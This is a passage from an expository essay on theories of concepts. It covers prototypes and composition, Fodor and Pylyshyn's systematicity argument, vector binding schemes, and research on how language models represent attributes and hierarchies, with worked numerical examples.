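Neither number stands for having fur. The salmon has a higher x than the cat and a higher y than the dog, so no threshold on either number alone picks out the animals with fur. Both rules use both numbers, and we could add a rule for another property without changing any of the vectors.

On this view, definitions are also products of concepts. The paper cites language models that can turn a word's vector into a plausible definition, and others that can find a suitable vector for a definition. Piantadosi and colleagues suggest that a long description can also produce a vector, which plays the same part as the vector for a word. This would explain what Barsalou called *ad hoc categories*, which people make up for a purpose, such as things to save from a burning house. People judge some things to be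 better examples of these categories than others, just as they do for birds, even if they have never thought of the category before.

If the vector doesn't list properties, something else has to give it its meaning. Their answer is *conceptual role*, the concept's relations to other concepts and its part in a larger process. They compare this to a computer that has only whole numbers and stores a fraction as a pair. To add two fractions, it uses the rule

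*(a, b) + (c, d) = (ad + cb, bd)*

so adding (1, 2) and (1, 3) gives (5, 6), or five sixths. Nothing about the pair (1, 2) itself makes the 1 a numerator. It is one because of how the rules for adding and multiplying use it. In the same way, two numbers represent a furry animal that barks only because of the rules that operate on them.

The comparison works well for arithmetic, where representing a fraction may require only getting the operations right. It is less convincing for DOG, which has to be about dogs and not just about something with the same role. The paper discusses enriching the vectors by grounding them in perception, but this brings back the question Fodor and Lepore put to Churchland about whether a concept's role or its connection to the world determines its content.

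The proposal also rules out less than its title suggests. Piantadosi and colleagues emphasise that vectors can encode lists, trees and computer programs. A vector could therefore encode a classical definition, a prototype or a set of exemplars. Evidence that people's concepts take one of these forms would not count against the theory, so the interesting claims are about which transformations people use and what those transformations preserve.

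Still, the proposal changes what the property view would have to mean. FUR is not part of DOG on the containment reading of "parts", because a person could use the vector without applying the rule for fur. It is part of DOG on the inferential reading, because the vector and the rule together make the person ready to infer that a dog has fur. The definition claim is harder to defend, because people can produce a definition in words from a concept, but that definition need not determine whether an animal falls under the concept. The stability claim holds only for the stored vector, since the features in use vary with the task, as they did for Barsalou's basketball.

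Properties are therefore still among the things a mind can get out of a concept, but they are no longer its ingredients. This makes it harder to say which properties belong to the concept. In a space with 1,000 dimensions, a rule that compares a weighted sum with a threshold can almost always separate any 500 of 1,000 concepts from the rest, even if the group is arbitrary, such as concepts whose English names contain a "k". A researcher who finds such a rule has found a feature of someone's concept only if the mind or network itself applies the rule when it sorts things or draws conclusions about them.

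## Can features and vectors be combined into new thoughts?

A rule can extract a feature from the vector for one concept, but a thought usually combines several concepts. Definitions are easy to combine, as in the BLACK CAT example. The definition of RED SQUARE is the union of the property lists for RED and SQUARE, so anyone who has both lists can think about red squares without learning anything else.

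Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988), in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, point out that many phrases apply to whatever fits both of their parts. "Good book" fits this pattern less neatly, because books, rests and fights are good for different reasons. They suggest that "good" still contributes the same meaning each time, roughly "answers to our interest in things of that kind". This would explain why we know that a good flurg answers to our interest in flurgs, even though we don't know what a flurg is.

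### A guppy is a typical pet fish

In 1981 the psychologists Daniel Osherson and Edward Smith argued that prototypes do not combine easily. A typical pet is a dog or a cat, and a typical fish is a cod or a trout. A guppy is neither a typical pet nor a typical fish, but it is a very typical pet fish.

They argued against a rule from *fuzzy set theory*, in which things belong to categories to a degree between 0 and 1. When two categories combine, the rule gives a thing the lower of its two degrees. If a guppy is a pet to degree 0.6 and a fish to degree 0.6, it can't be a pet fish to a degree higher than 0.6. The rule also has absurd consequences. Something that is an apple to degree 0.5 is a non-apple to degree 0.5, so the rule makes it "an apple that is not an apple" to degree 0.5, when the right answer is surely 0.

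Fodor drew a broader conclusion. In the version that Fodor and Lepore (1996), in *The red herring and the pet fish*, call the Standard Objection, the argument is:

1. People can think an unlimited number of new thoughts, so concepts must be compositional.
2. Prototypes are not compositional.
3. So concepts are not prototypes.

They apply the same objection to exemplars. Fodor had also argued that some complex concepts have no prototype at all. We understand "grandmothers most of whose grandchildren married dentists", but few of us have any idea what such a grandmother is typically like.

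### Composite prototypes

The guppy shows that we cannot calculate typicality for PET FISH from typicality for PET and typicality for FISH, but we may still be able to build a prototype of PET FISH from the other two prototypes. In James Hampton's model, people pool the properties of both concepts and give each property a new weight based on its importance to each concept. A property that is necessary for either concept stays necessary for the combination. People then remove properties of one concept that conflict with the other, and may add some that they know from experience.

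The table applies a simple version of the model to invented weights. This version averages each property's two weights, counting a missing weight as 0, and drops two properties because fish have no fur and people don't normally eat their pets.

| Property | PET | FISH | PET FISH | Guppy | Cod | Dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lives in a home | 6 | 0 | 3 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Has fur | 4 | 0 | dropped | No | No | Yes |
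| Lives in water | 0 | 4 | 2 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Has fins | 0 | 2 | 1 | Yes | Yes | No |
| People eat it | 0 | 4 | dropped | No | Yes | No |
| **Total** | **10** | **10** | **6** | | | |

The guppy scores 6 out of 10 as a pet and 6 out of 10 as a fish, but 6 out of 6 as a pet fish. The dog, a perfect example of a pet, and the cod, a perfect example of a fish, each score only 3 out of 6 as a pet fish. The guppy does better on the combined concept because that concept leaves out the properties the guppy lacks.

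*Combining Prototypes* (Smith, Osherson and colleagues, 1988) offers a related model for phrases such as "red apple". The adjective selects one attribute of the noun's prototype, colour, sets its value to red and gives colour more weight. This works for red apples but not for the wooden spoons mentioned earlier, because the model changes a spoon's material without changing its expected size.

Hampton's experiments also produced evidence against the idea that people combine concepts simply by combining their definitions. People who denied that chess is a sport often accepted it as "a sport which is a game". If they had been checking chess against two definitions, they would have rejected it, since they had already decided it wasn't a sport. Their answers make more sense if they compared chess with a composite prototype, so that being a very typical game could make up for not being much like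 a sport.

Hampton's model has difficulty with properties that come from experience. People say that pet birds live in cages and can talk, but they do not say this of pets or birds in general. Fodor can reply that these properties come from knowledge about pet birds, not from the concepts PET and BIRD. Someone who has never seen a pet bird can still understand the phrase "pet bird", so the concept cannot depend on knowing about cages.

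I think this reply succeeds against the theory that a concept is only its prototype. But a prototype theorist can say that people combine the old prototypes when they have no other information, and revise the result when they learn more. *Combining Prototypes* also concedes that a prototype is only part of a concept's content, and that some complex concepts have no prototype. On that view, something other than the prototype determines what counts as a pet fish, and the prototype only has to explain which pet fish seem typical.

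### Who loves whom?

Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that most thoughts require more than pooling the properties of concepts. For example, a set of active features cannot distinguish "John loves Mary" from "Mary loves John".

An obvious repair is to use separate features for each role, so that the first thought becomes the set {JOHN-AS-SUBJECT, LOVES, MARY-AS-OBJECT}. Hinton's family-tree network did something similar by using one group of units for the person in the question and another for the answer. Fodor and Pylyshyn show that the repair fails when a thought has two parts. "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" has the same features as "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary", since nothing connects Mary with the loving rather than the hating. We could add more specific features, such as JOHN-AS-LOVER-OF-MARY, but 1,000 names and 100 verbs would require 100 million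 of them.

Separate features also fail to explain why anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. Fodor and Pylyshyn call this *systematicity*, meaning that the ability to think some thoughts brings with it the ability to think related ones. They contrast it with learning a language from a phrase book, where someone could memorise the sentence for "Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat" without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. They expect most animals to be systematic too, since it would be strange to find one that could learn to choose a picture of a square larger than a triangle but could never learn to choose one of a triangle larger than a square.

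In a symbol system, systematicity comes from thoughts sharing the same parts. The representation of "John loves Mary" is built by arranging symbols for John, loving and Mary, and a system that can do this can also rearrange them to represent "Mary loves John". But if JOHN-AS-SUBJECT and JOHN-AS-OBJECT are single features, they have no more in common with each other than either has with HAS-A-HANDLE, so a mind could easily have one without the other.

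This argument is not directly about what concepts like CUP consist of. HAS-A-HANDLE may be a feature of CUP, but Fodor and Pylyshyn deny that this makes it part of CUP the way the word "Mary" is part of the sentence "John loves Mary". So the decomposition claim could be true without explaining systematicity.

Fodor and Pylyshyn's conclusion amounts to a dilemma for connectionists. If a network has no structured representations, it can't explain systematicity. If it has them, and processes that respond to their structure, it only implements a symbol system. Connectionism would then not be a new theory of thought, just as a theory of molecules is not a new theory of geology.

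### Fillers and roles

Smolensky accepted that people are systematic, but looked for a way to represent structure in vectors. He treated a thought as a set of *fillers*, such as JOHN and MARY, each in a *role*, such as SUBJECT or OBJECT. Fillers and roles each have a vector. To join, or *bind*, a filler f to a role r, one takes their *tensor product*, a table that contains every entry of f multiplied by every entry of r:

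*(f ⊗ r)ᵢⱼ = fᵢ × rⱼ*

The sum of these tables represents the whole thought. As a small example without the verb, suppose JOHN is (1, 2), MARY is (3, 1), SUBJECT is (1, 1) and OBJECT is (1, −1).

| | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| JOHN ⊗ SUBJECT | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |
| MARY ⊗ OBJECT | 3, −3 | 1, −1 |
| **Sum: John loves Mary** | **4, −2** | **3, 1** |
| MARY ⊗ SUBJECT | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |
| JOHN ⊗ OBJECT | 1, −1 | 2, −2 |
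| **Sum: Mary loves John** | **4, 2** | **3, −1** |

The two thoughts now have different representations. To find the subject of the first thought, we multiply each row by SUBJECT, entry by entry, and add up the results. The first row gives 4 − 2 = 2 and the second gives 3 + 1 = 4. Dividing both by 2, the squared length of the role vector, gives (1, 2), which is JOHN. Multiplying by OBJECT in the same way gives (3, 1), which is MARY. This step, called *unbinding*, is exact here because the role vectors are at right angles. A suitable version of it is exact whenever no role vector is a weighted sum of the others.

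The drawback is that the representations become large. Combining a filler vector of 1,000 entries with a role vector of 10 requires 10,000 numbers, and a clause inside another clause requires ten times as many.

### Binding with plus and minus ones

*Vector-symbolic architectures* avoid this growth by keeping every vector the same length. In one of the simplest schemes, every entry of the basic vectors is 1 or −1, and we bind a role to a filler by multiplying their vectors entry by entry. The example below uses vectors with eight entries.

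| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUBJECT | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| JOHN | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| **SUBJECT × JOHN** | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| VERB | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| LOVES | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **VERB × LOVES** | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| OBJECT | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
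| MARY | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| **OBJECT × MARY** | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| **Sum of the three pairs** | 3 | −3 | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

The last row represents "John loves Mary". To find the subject, we multiply it by SUBJECT again. Since 1 × 1 and −1 × −1 are both 1, the second multiplication cancels the first and leaves JOHN. But it also multiplies the other two pairs by SUBJECT, which adds noise.

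| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUBJECT × sum | 3 | 3 | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| JOHN | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Noise | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | −2 |

The result differs from JOHN, and its last two entries have the wrong sign. We therefore compare it with each known filler by multiplying corresponding entries and adding the products. The filler with the highest score is the answer. The next table gives the scores for this thought and for "Mary loves John", which we build from the same vectors by swapping the names.

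| What we ask for | JOHN | LOVES | MARY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject of "John loves Mary" | **8** | 0 | −4 |
| Verb of "John loves Mary" | 0 | **8** | −4 |
| Object of "John loves Mary" | −4 | 0 | **8** |
| Subject of "Mary loves John" | 0 | 0 | **4** |
| Verb of "Mary loves John" | 0 | 0 | −4 |
| Object of "Mary loves John" | **4** | 0 | 0 |

The method recovers who loves whom in both cases, but it fails to recover the verb of "Mary loves John", where JOHN and LOVES tie at 0. This happens because the vectors have only eight entries. If they were random and had 10,000 entries, the right filler would score about 10,000 and a wrong one would usually score within a few hundred of 0, since the noise grows only with the square root of the number of entries.

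Nested thoughts need one more operation. Multiplying by SUBJECT twice cancels out, so when a whole clause is a subject, the subject within that clause would lose both its labels. Multiply-Add-Permute can avoid this by also shuffling each vector's entries in a fixed order. Simply adding vectors would not be enough to connect a cause with its effect, although Piantadosi and colleagues, who draw on such schemes, suggest it might be. The sum would be the same for "the lightning caused the fire" and "the fire caused the lightning."

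These schemes show that a vector can distinguish "John loves Mary" from "Mary loves John" without a separate feature for each combination. They are also compatible with the property view, because the vector for JOHN could itself be a pattern of features. It is less clear whether they escape the dilemma. In a conventional symbol system, the representation of a complex thought literally contains the representations of its parts. No entry in our sum belongs to JOHN alone, so Fodor and McLaughlin objected that JOHN isn't actually present and therefore can't cause anything. But JOHN does affect every entry, and a later process can recover it, so it seems able to influence what the system does.

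### Systematic behaviour and its explanation

A researcher can design a network that binds fillers to roles, but a network that learns from examples might not learn to do this. In 2023 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni reported that training could make a network systematic. They trained it on many small artificial languages, in which some made-up words stood for coloured discs and others for operations, such as repeating a disc three times. They then gave it a few examples from a new language and tested whether it could interpret a new string of words.

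Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, tested the same network on 100 new strings, with every possible pairing of words and colours. It always interpreted 51 strings correctly and 25 incorrectly. The results for the other 24 depended on the pairing. On one string, its accuracy was 62% when the colour it had to use in a new way was green and 16% when it was yellow. It could learn words for repeating a disc two to eight times, the range in its training, but not once or nine times. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) likewise concludes that neural networks still lack human-like systematic compositionality.

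The failures are striking, but they come from one small network, and nobody has tested people on the same strings. Goodale and Mascarenhas also make the more basic point that even perfect behaviour would not meet Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge. If a language had only four sentences, *aRa*, *aRb*, *bRa* and *bRb*, a speaker who had memorised all four would make no mistakes, but the memorised list would not explain why no speaker knows only three. They concede that someone could also contrive a symbol system that produces only three. The advantage of symbol systems is that they have no such gaps unless somebody adds a rule to create them.

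In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) take the opposite view. Large language models can write a Shakespearean poem that proves there are infinitely many primes, a combination unlikely to appear in their training data. People are not perfectly systematic either, and both people and models judge an argument's logic partly by how believable its conclusion is. Griffiths and colleagues still see a gap between networks and people, but a smaller one than ever. They propose that symbols describe the problem a mind has to solve, while something more like a neural network describes how the mind solves it. They acknowledge that the networks acquired these abilities from data that symbolic systems had produced, such as language and computer code.

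### Symbols that nobody built in

Behaviour alone cannot show whether a network uses fillers and roles, so McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, examined networks' internal vectors. They first guessed which roles a network uses, such as a word's position in a sentence. They then found vectors for the fillers and roles whose tensor products, after a fixed linear transformation, came as close as possible to the network's own vectors. Finally, they replaced the network's vectors with these approximations and checked whether it still gave the right answers.

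In GPT-OSS, a language model whose weights OpenAI has published, it nearly always did. They tested six tasks in arithmetic, logic, programming and grammar, and with the best choice of roles, accuracy was never more than 2.4 percentage points below the model's own. They could also use the method to edit a thought. In the model's representation of a sentence about a clever doctor who helped a lawyer, they could move "clever" from the doctor to the lawyer by subtracting one filler-role pair and adding another. Across 31 kinds of edit, the model responded 90% of the time as if it had read the edited version.

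The approximations also worked for pairs that the researchers had left out of the fitting. For example, they could omit every sentence with "scientist" as the subject and still predict how a network would represent one. This suggests that the network represents SCIENTIST in much the same way whatever its role, which is close to what Fodor and McLaughlin demanded of COFFEE. The result is also evidence for a limited kind of stability, since the filler stays the same while the whole pattern changes.

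These findings have important limits. The researchers supplied the possible roles themselves and used simple, formulaic inputs. They claim only that the resulting vectors have the structure of tensor products, not that the networks compute them. A network whose vectors have this structure may still be unable to use it for new combinations. In earlier work by Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen, networks trained with "hedgehog" only as a subject often made mistakes when it was an object. McCoy and colleagues suggest that a network may develop orderly representations only for the combinations it was trained on.

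They reject both sides of Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma in favour of Smolensky's view that networks approximate symbol systems without fully implementing them. One experiment supports this view especially well. They trained a second network to reconstruct a complex sentence from GPT-OSS's vector for the full stop at the end. It reconstructed 71% of sentences perfectly from the model's own vectors, but 96% from the tensor-product approximations of them, although it had never seen these approximations in training. The simplest explanation is that GPT-OSS's vectors follow a symbolic pattern with some deviations, which the approximations remove. It is still unclear whether the deviations are just noise or help the model with less rule-governed parts of language.

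### Does the hardware matter?

Fodor and Pylyshyn thought that facts about neurons reveal very little about the structure of thought. Like a brain, a conventional computer is a network of simple elements that excite one another, yet it processes symbols. Piccinini (2025), in *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought*, replies that a system can process only the kinds of representation that its hardware supports, so neuroscience can rule out some theories of thought. Fodor's language of thought requires digital symbols, like the strings of digits in a computer. Piccinini argues that neurons do not encode information digitally, and that this rules out Fodor's version.

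Piccinini still allows for a language of thought. Some neural representations could have parts that work like subjects and predicates, while the processes that operate on them respond to much more than this structure. If so, it would be wrong to say that the brain is "merely implementing" a symbol system, because the hardware would affect how people think as well as how fast. Piccinini leaves a detailed model of such a language for later work. Tensor products are one candidate, but the evidence for them comes from artificial networks. McCoy and colleagues say that only recordings from brains could show whether people use them too.

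## Do language models encode concepts as sets of attributes?

If a language model's vector for "John loves Mary" is structured into fillers and roles, we can still ask what each filler's vector contains. According to the *linear representation hypothesis*, a model represents each attribute by a direction in its vector space. For example, the presence of fur increases along the *attribute direction* for having fur. If the vector for DOG has a position along many such directions, it describes a dog's properties even though no single unit has to stand for any one property.

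A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. It turns the text so far into a vector, c, and has a fixed vector, t, for each token in its vocabulary. It multiplies the corresponding entries of c and t and adds up the products to get the *dot product*, c · t. The token's probability is proportional to e^(c · t). Researchers look for attribute directions among both kinds of vector.

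### The direction for fur

The simplest way to find the direction for an attribute is to average the vectors of things that have it and subtract the average of those that don't. In the earlier example of animals with two numbers each, the furry animals, DOG (0.9, 0.2) and CAT (0.2, 0.9), have an average of (0.55, 0.55). The other two, SALMON (0.4, 0.3) and ROBIN (0.3, 0.4), have an average of (0.35, 0.35). The difference, (0.2, 0.2), is the direction for fur. Its dot product is 0.22 with the vector of each furry animal and 0.14 with each of the other two, so a threshold of 0.18 separates the two groups.

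We can also use the direction to change a vector. Adding (0.2, 0.2) to SALMON gives (0.6, 0.5), which counts as furry. The salmon still doesn't bark, because barking depends on x − y, which stays at 0.1. The formal version of the hypothesis requires that moving along an attribute's direction make that attribute more probable without changing unrelated attributes.

This is harder in real models. If most of the furry animals in a sample live on land, the difference between the averages may partly reflect living on land. A direction can also separate two groups of words without the model using it. Hugging Face's *J-Space* says that anyone who claims to have found a model's representation of a concept should provide a way to identify it, evidence that it has a causal role, and evidence that the model uses the same representation in different contexts.

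### Birds as animals with something added

We can find a direction for MALE by contrasting male words with female ones, but ANIMAL has no natural opposite to contrast it with. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2025) showed how to represent a feature like being an animal as a vector, with a length as well as a direction. They tested the idea on the models Gemma and LLaMA-3 with more than 900 concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns into categories and subcategories.

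Their account of hierarchies starts from the idea that turning a bird into a fish should change what kind of animal it is, but not whether it is an animal. Suppose the vectors are as follows.

| Concept | Vector | Difference from ANIMAL | Dot product with ANIMAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANIMAL | (2, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 4 |
| BIRD | (2, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | 4 |
| FISH | (2, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) | 4 |
| MAMMAL | (2, −1, −1) | (0, −1, −1) | 4 |

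What distinguishes each kind of animal is at right angles to ANIMAL, so replacing BIRD with FISH doesn't change the last column. BIRD, FISH and MAMMAL are the corners of a triangle. More kinds of animal would form a *polytope*, the general term for a flat-sided figure in any number of dimensions.

This geometry resembles the classical view's nested definitions, in which ROBIN includes the features of BIRD, but it shows at most that the narrower concept contains the broader one. The vector that turns ANIMAL into BIRD does not identify what distinguishes birds from other animals, such as feathers or wings.

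### Toasters, penguins and jelly

*The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, a forum post about an earlier workshop version of the paper, applies the same method to categories that should not have this structure. One list grouped emotion words under headings such as joy and sadness. Another sorted random words into five categories, one of which included "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly". The right angles appeared in both lists, and the nonsense categories formed the same kind of shape as the animals. Joy and sadness were roughly at right angles, although one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions.

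The post's explanation is that almost any two directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly at right angles. The *cosine* of two vectors, their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. For two random directions in n dimensions, it is typically about 1/√n away from 0. Vectors in Gemma 2B have 2,048 entries, so the cosine is typically about 0.02 away from 0, which puts the angle about 1.3 degrees from a right angle. The shapes are also unsurprising, since any three points form a triangle unless they lie on one line.

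In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Andres Nava and Matthieu Wyart repeated the test after giving concepts the wrong parents. If the vectors for BIRD and FURNITURE are equally long and at right angles, then BIRD − FURNITURE has a cosine of −0.71 with FURNITURE, so the test fails. In Gemma, the cosines were close to 0 for the right parents and far from 0 for the wrong ones. Random directions alone would not produce this difference.

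But the check doesn't fully answer the post. The nonsense categories were also properly nested, because the list of all the nonsense words included every word in the first category. A method that estimates a category's vector from its words may produce right angles whenever one list contains another, whatever the words mean. In that case, the right angles would partly reflect how the researchers had arranged the words.

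### Hierarchies from word counts

Nava and Wyart also explain why models have a hierarchical geometry in the first place. Words that are close together in WordNet tend to occur close together in text. For words d steps apart in their version of the hierarchy, they fitted the curve

*f(d) = 1.967 × e^(−1.235d)*

where a value of 0 means that the words occur together only as often as chance would predict. In a small family tree of organisms, the curve gives the following values for "bird".

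| Other word | Steps from "bird" | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Animal | 1 | 0.57 |
| Fish | 2 | 0.17 |
| Plant | 3 | 0.05 |
| Flower | 4 | 0.01 |

They proved that in word vectors based on such a table, the strongest contrast between branches separates animals from plants, and weaker ones separate birds from fish and flowers from trees. Saxe and colleagues had found the same order in a network that learned properties, but here the data are only word counts. The pattern appeared in both Gemma 2B and word2vec, a much simpler model that learns from which words occur near one another. Artificial vectors calculated from the curve alone also came close to passing Park and colleagues' test.

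So a model could have this geometry without any special mechanism for representing kinds. This weakens the case for reading the geometry as a set of nested definitions. The vectors may still contain information about properties, because the word counts may depend on properties too. Nava and Wyart think words with similar attributes occur together more often, which would be enough to arrange the vectors by attribute.

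### Formal concepts

Xiong (2026), in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, objects that Park and colleagues describe a category only by its members and leave out the attributes those members share. He combines attribute directions with *formal concept analysis*, a mathematical theory that starts from a table of objects and attributes.

| | Has feathers | Lays eggs | Flies | Hunts |
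|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eagle | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sparrow | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Penguin | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Bat | No | No | Yes | Yes |

A *formal concept* is a pair (A, B), where A is a set of objects and B a set of attributes, such that

*B contains exactly the attributes that all the objects in A share, and A contains exactly the objects that have all the attributes in B.*

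The eagle and the sparrow both have feathers, lay eggs and fly. Nothing else in the table has all three attributes, so these two animals and three attributes form a formal concept. Having feathers does not form one by itself, because all three animals with feathers also lay eggs, so the set must include laying eggs too. Of the 16 possible sets of attributes, eight belong to formal concepts. Some of these concepts have no ordinary name, such as the one that groups the eagle, the penguin and the bat because they hunt.

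Formal concepts form a hierarchy, called a *lattice*, in which narrower concepts have fewer objects and more attributes. Any two have a *meet*, the broadest concept that falls under both, and a *join*, the narrowest concept that covers both. If one concept covers the eagle and the sparrow, and another covers the eagle and the penguin, their meet covers only the eagle and their join covers all three birds.

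Every formal concept has a classical definition within its table, since each attribute in B is necessary and all of them together are sufficient. But this follows from how the theory defines a concept, so it is not evidence that BIRD has a definition. Xiong's example of a possible definition of BIRD is flying, having feathers and laying eggs, which excludes the penguin in the table above.

### Where the half-spaces overlap

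To connect the table to a model's vectors, Xiong gives each attribute a direction d and a threshold τ. An object with vector v has the attribute if v · d is at least τ. The attribute therefore corresponds to a *half-space*, the region on one side of a flat boundary. In the invented two-dimensional example below, the boundaries are straight lines, and bold marks the numbers that reach the threshold.

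| Attribute | Direction | Threshold | Eagle (2, 2) | Sparrow (3, 3) | Penguin (0, 2) | Bat (2, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has feathers | (0, 1) | 1 | **2** | **3** | **2** | 0 |
| Lays eggs | (−1, 2) | 0 | **2** | **3** | **4** | −2 |
| Flies | (1, 0) | 1 | **2** | **3** | 0 | **2** |
| Hunts | (−1, −1) | −5 | **−4** | −6 | **−2** | **−2** |

Two numbers per animal are enough to reproduce the table of four attributes. The concept of a flying, feathered egg-layer is the region where three of the half-spaces overlap, which contains only the eagle and the sparrow. Adding the half-space for hunting leaves only the eagle. Any region where half-spaces overlap works like a classical definition.

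Xiong tested the idea with nouns for animals, plants, food, events and cognition. He took the hierarchy from WordNet and had a separate language model, GPT-4o, propose attributes such as "has fur" and mark which objects had them. He calculated a vector for each object in three open models, averaging over synonyms such as "German shepherd" and "alsatian". He fitted each attribute's direction to the labelled objects with a refined version of subtracting averages, and set the threshold halfway between the objects with the attribute and those without it.

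The table gives the best result among the three models for each subject. *F1* combines the percentage of objects picked out by the method that have the attribute with the percentage of objects with the attribute that the method picks out. The baseline is a simpler method based on average vectors.

| Subject | F1 for attributes | Baseline | F1 for the hierarchy | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 83.2% | 63.7% | 77.1% | 66.7% |
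| Plants | 83.2% | 63.3% | 71.4% | 63.8% |
| Food | 80.1% | 68.1% | 75.6% | 55.7% |
| Events | 71.5% | 63.9% | 68.3% | 59.1% |
| Cognition | 75.4% | 68.4% | 69.6% | 56.8% |

Random guessing scored about 45% to 50% on attributes. The directions beat the baseline in every comparison except the plant hierarchy in Mistral-7B. Larger models did better, especially on events and cognition.

These results support the idea that one can read attributes from the vectors. But GPT-4o supplied both the attributes and the answers, so the test measures how far the three models' vectors agree with GPT-4o's judgements. It also doesn't show that the three models use these attributes, because Xiong reads information out of the vectors without changing them to see how the models respond.

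### Definitions or prototypes?

Real vectors do not fall neatly on either side of a threshold, so Xiong lets an object have an attribute to a degree:

*degree = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(v · d − τ)))*

With α at 1, the eagle in the example flies to degree 0.73 and the penguin to degree 0.27. A larger α pushes these numbers towards 1 and 0. Attributes that come in degrees still allow definitions, because we can choose a cut-off and count everything above it as having the attribute. Xiong proves that any cut-off produces a complete lattice of formal concepts. But different cut-offs can produce different lattices, and we can't tell from the proof which one the model uses, if any.

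The test of the hierarchy is further from the classical view. To decide whether one concept falls under another, Xiong doesn't check whether it meets every condition. He gives each concept a profile of values, one per attribute, and scales the profile to a length of 1. If a and b are the values of concepts A and B on an attribute, the score is

*Inclusion of A in B = sum of φ(b) × σ(a), divided by the sum of φ(b)*

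where φ(b) = ln(1 + e^b) is the weight of the attribute and σ(a) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a)) measures how strongly A has it. Applying this formula to invented profiles gives the following scores.

| Attribute | BIRD | Weight | EAGLE | PENGUIN | BAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has feathers | 0.7 | 1.10 | 0.5 | 0.7 | −0.7 |
| Lays eggs | 0.5 | 0.97 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Flies | 0.5 | 0.97 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
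| Hunts | −0.1 | 0.64 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| **Inclusion in BIRD** | | | **0.62** | **0.55** | **0.45** |

With a cut-off of 0.5, PENGUIN now falls under BIRD, because its feathers and eggs make up for its not flying. This is a weighted sum with a threshold, as in prototype theory. Since no value in a profile can exceed 1, the score always lies between about 0.27 and 0.73, so no concept is fully included in another. The 77.1% therefore supports the decomposition claim, at least on the inferential reading, but not the definition claim, since the method reaches that figure without definitions.

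Xiong's results for combined concepts support the same conclusion. In the exact theory, the meet of HORSE and ZEBRA should cover only things with all the attributes of both. The graded version gives the meet the lower of the two concepts' values for each attribute. HORSE has a low value for stripes, so the meet does not require them. Xiong's method ranked "pony", "stallion" and "mare" among the top terms for this meet, though none of them is a kind of zebra.

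### Months on a circle

Some attributes need more than one direction. Joshua Engels and colleagues found inherently multi-dimensional features in language models. Dhruva Karkada and colleagues use word counts to explain the shapes such features form, as Nava and Wyart do for hierarchies. If the counts for two months depend on how close the months are in the year, the vectors for the months should form a circle. By the same reasoning, the vectors for cities should form something like a map.

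Suppose the months lie 30 degrees apart on a circle, with January at (1, 0), April at (0, 1), July at (−1, 0) and October at (0, −1). The first number distinguishes winter from summer but is 0 for both April and October, so we need the second number to tell them apart. There is also no single direction for "one month later". Going from January to February adds (−0.13, 0.5), while going from July to August adds the opposite, (0.13, −0.5).

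Circular features are a problem for the view that every feature is a single direction, but less of a problem for linearity in general. In the Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of publications, researchers at Anthropic distinguish the claim that features are one-dimensional from the claim that they behave linearly. They consider the second more important and expect most research methods to still work if the first is false. Circles also don't refute the decomposition claim, because time of year can be a property of July even if its values form a circle. But they do show that a list of yes-or-no attributes describes some concepts poorly. Fodor and Lepore's question about what the axes stand for also applies here, since neither axis of the circle has to stand for anything by itself.

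A different problem is that there may be more than one correct way to divide a vector into features. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* argues that the features a model uses need not form a basis for its activations, meaning a set of vectors that we can add up to recover each activation. Suppose a model represents ELEPHANT as (3, 1), with 3 for size and 1 for greyness. One part of the model might use this vector as a bundle of properties and respond to the size, while another might use it as a single unit and respond only to vectors close to (3, 1), that is, to elephants. LARGE and ELEPHANT would then both be features of the model. But we can't write the vector as the sum of an elephant, its size and its greyness, because that would count the size and greyness twice and give (6, 2).

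### How context moves a concept

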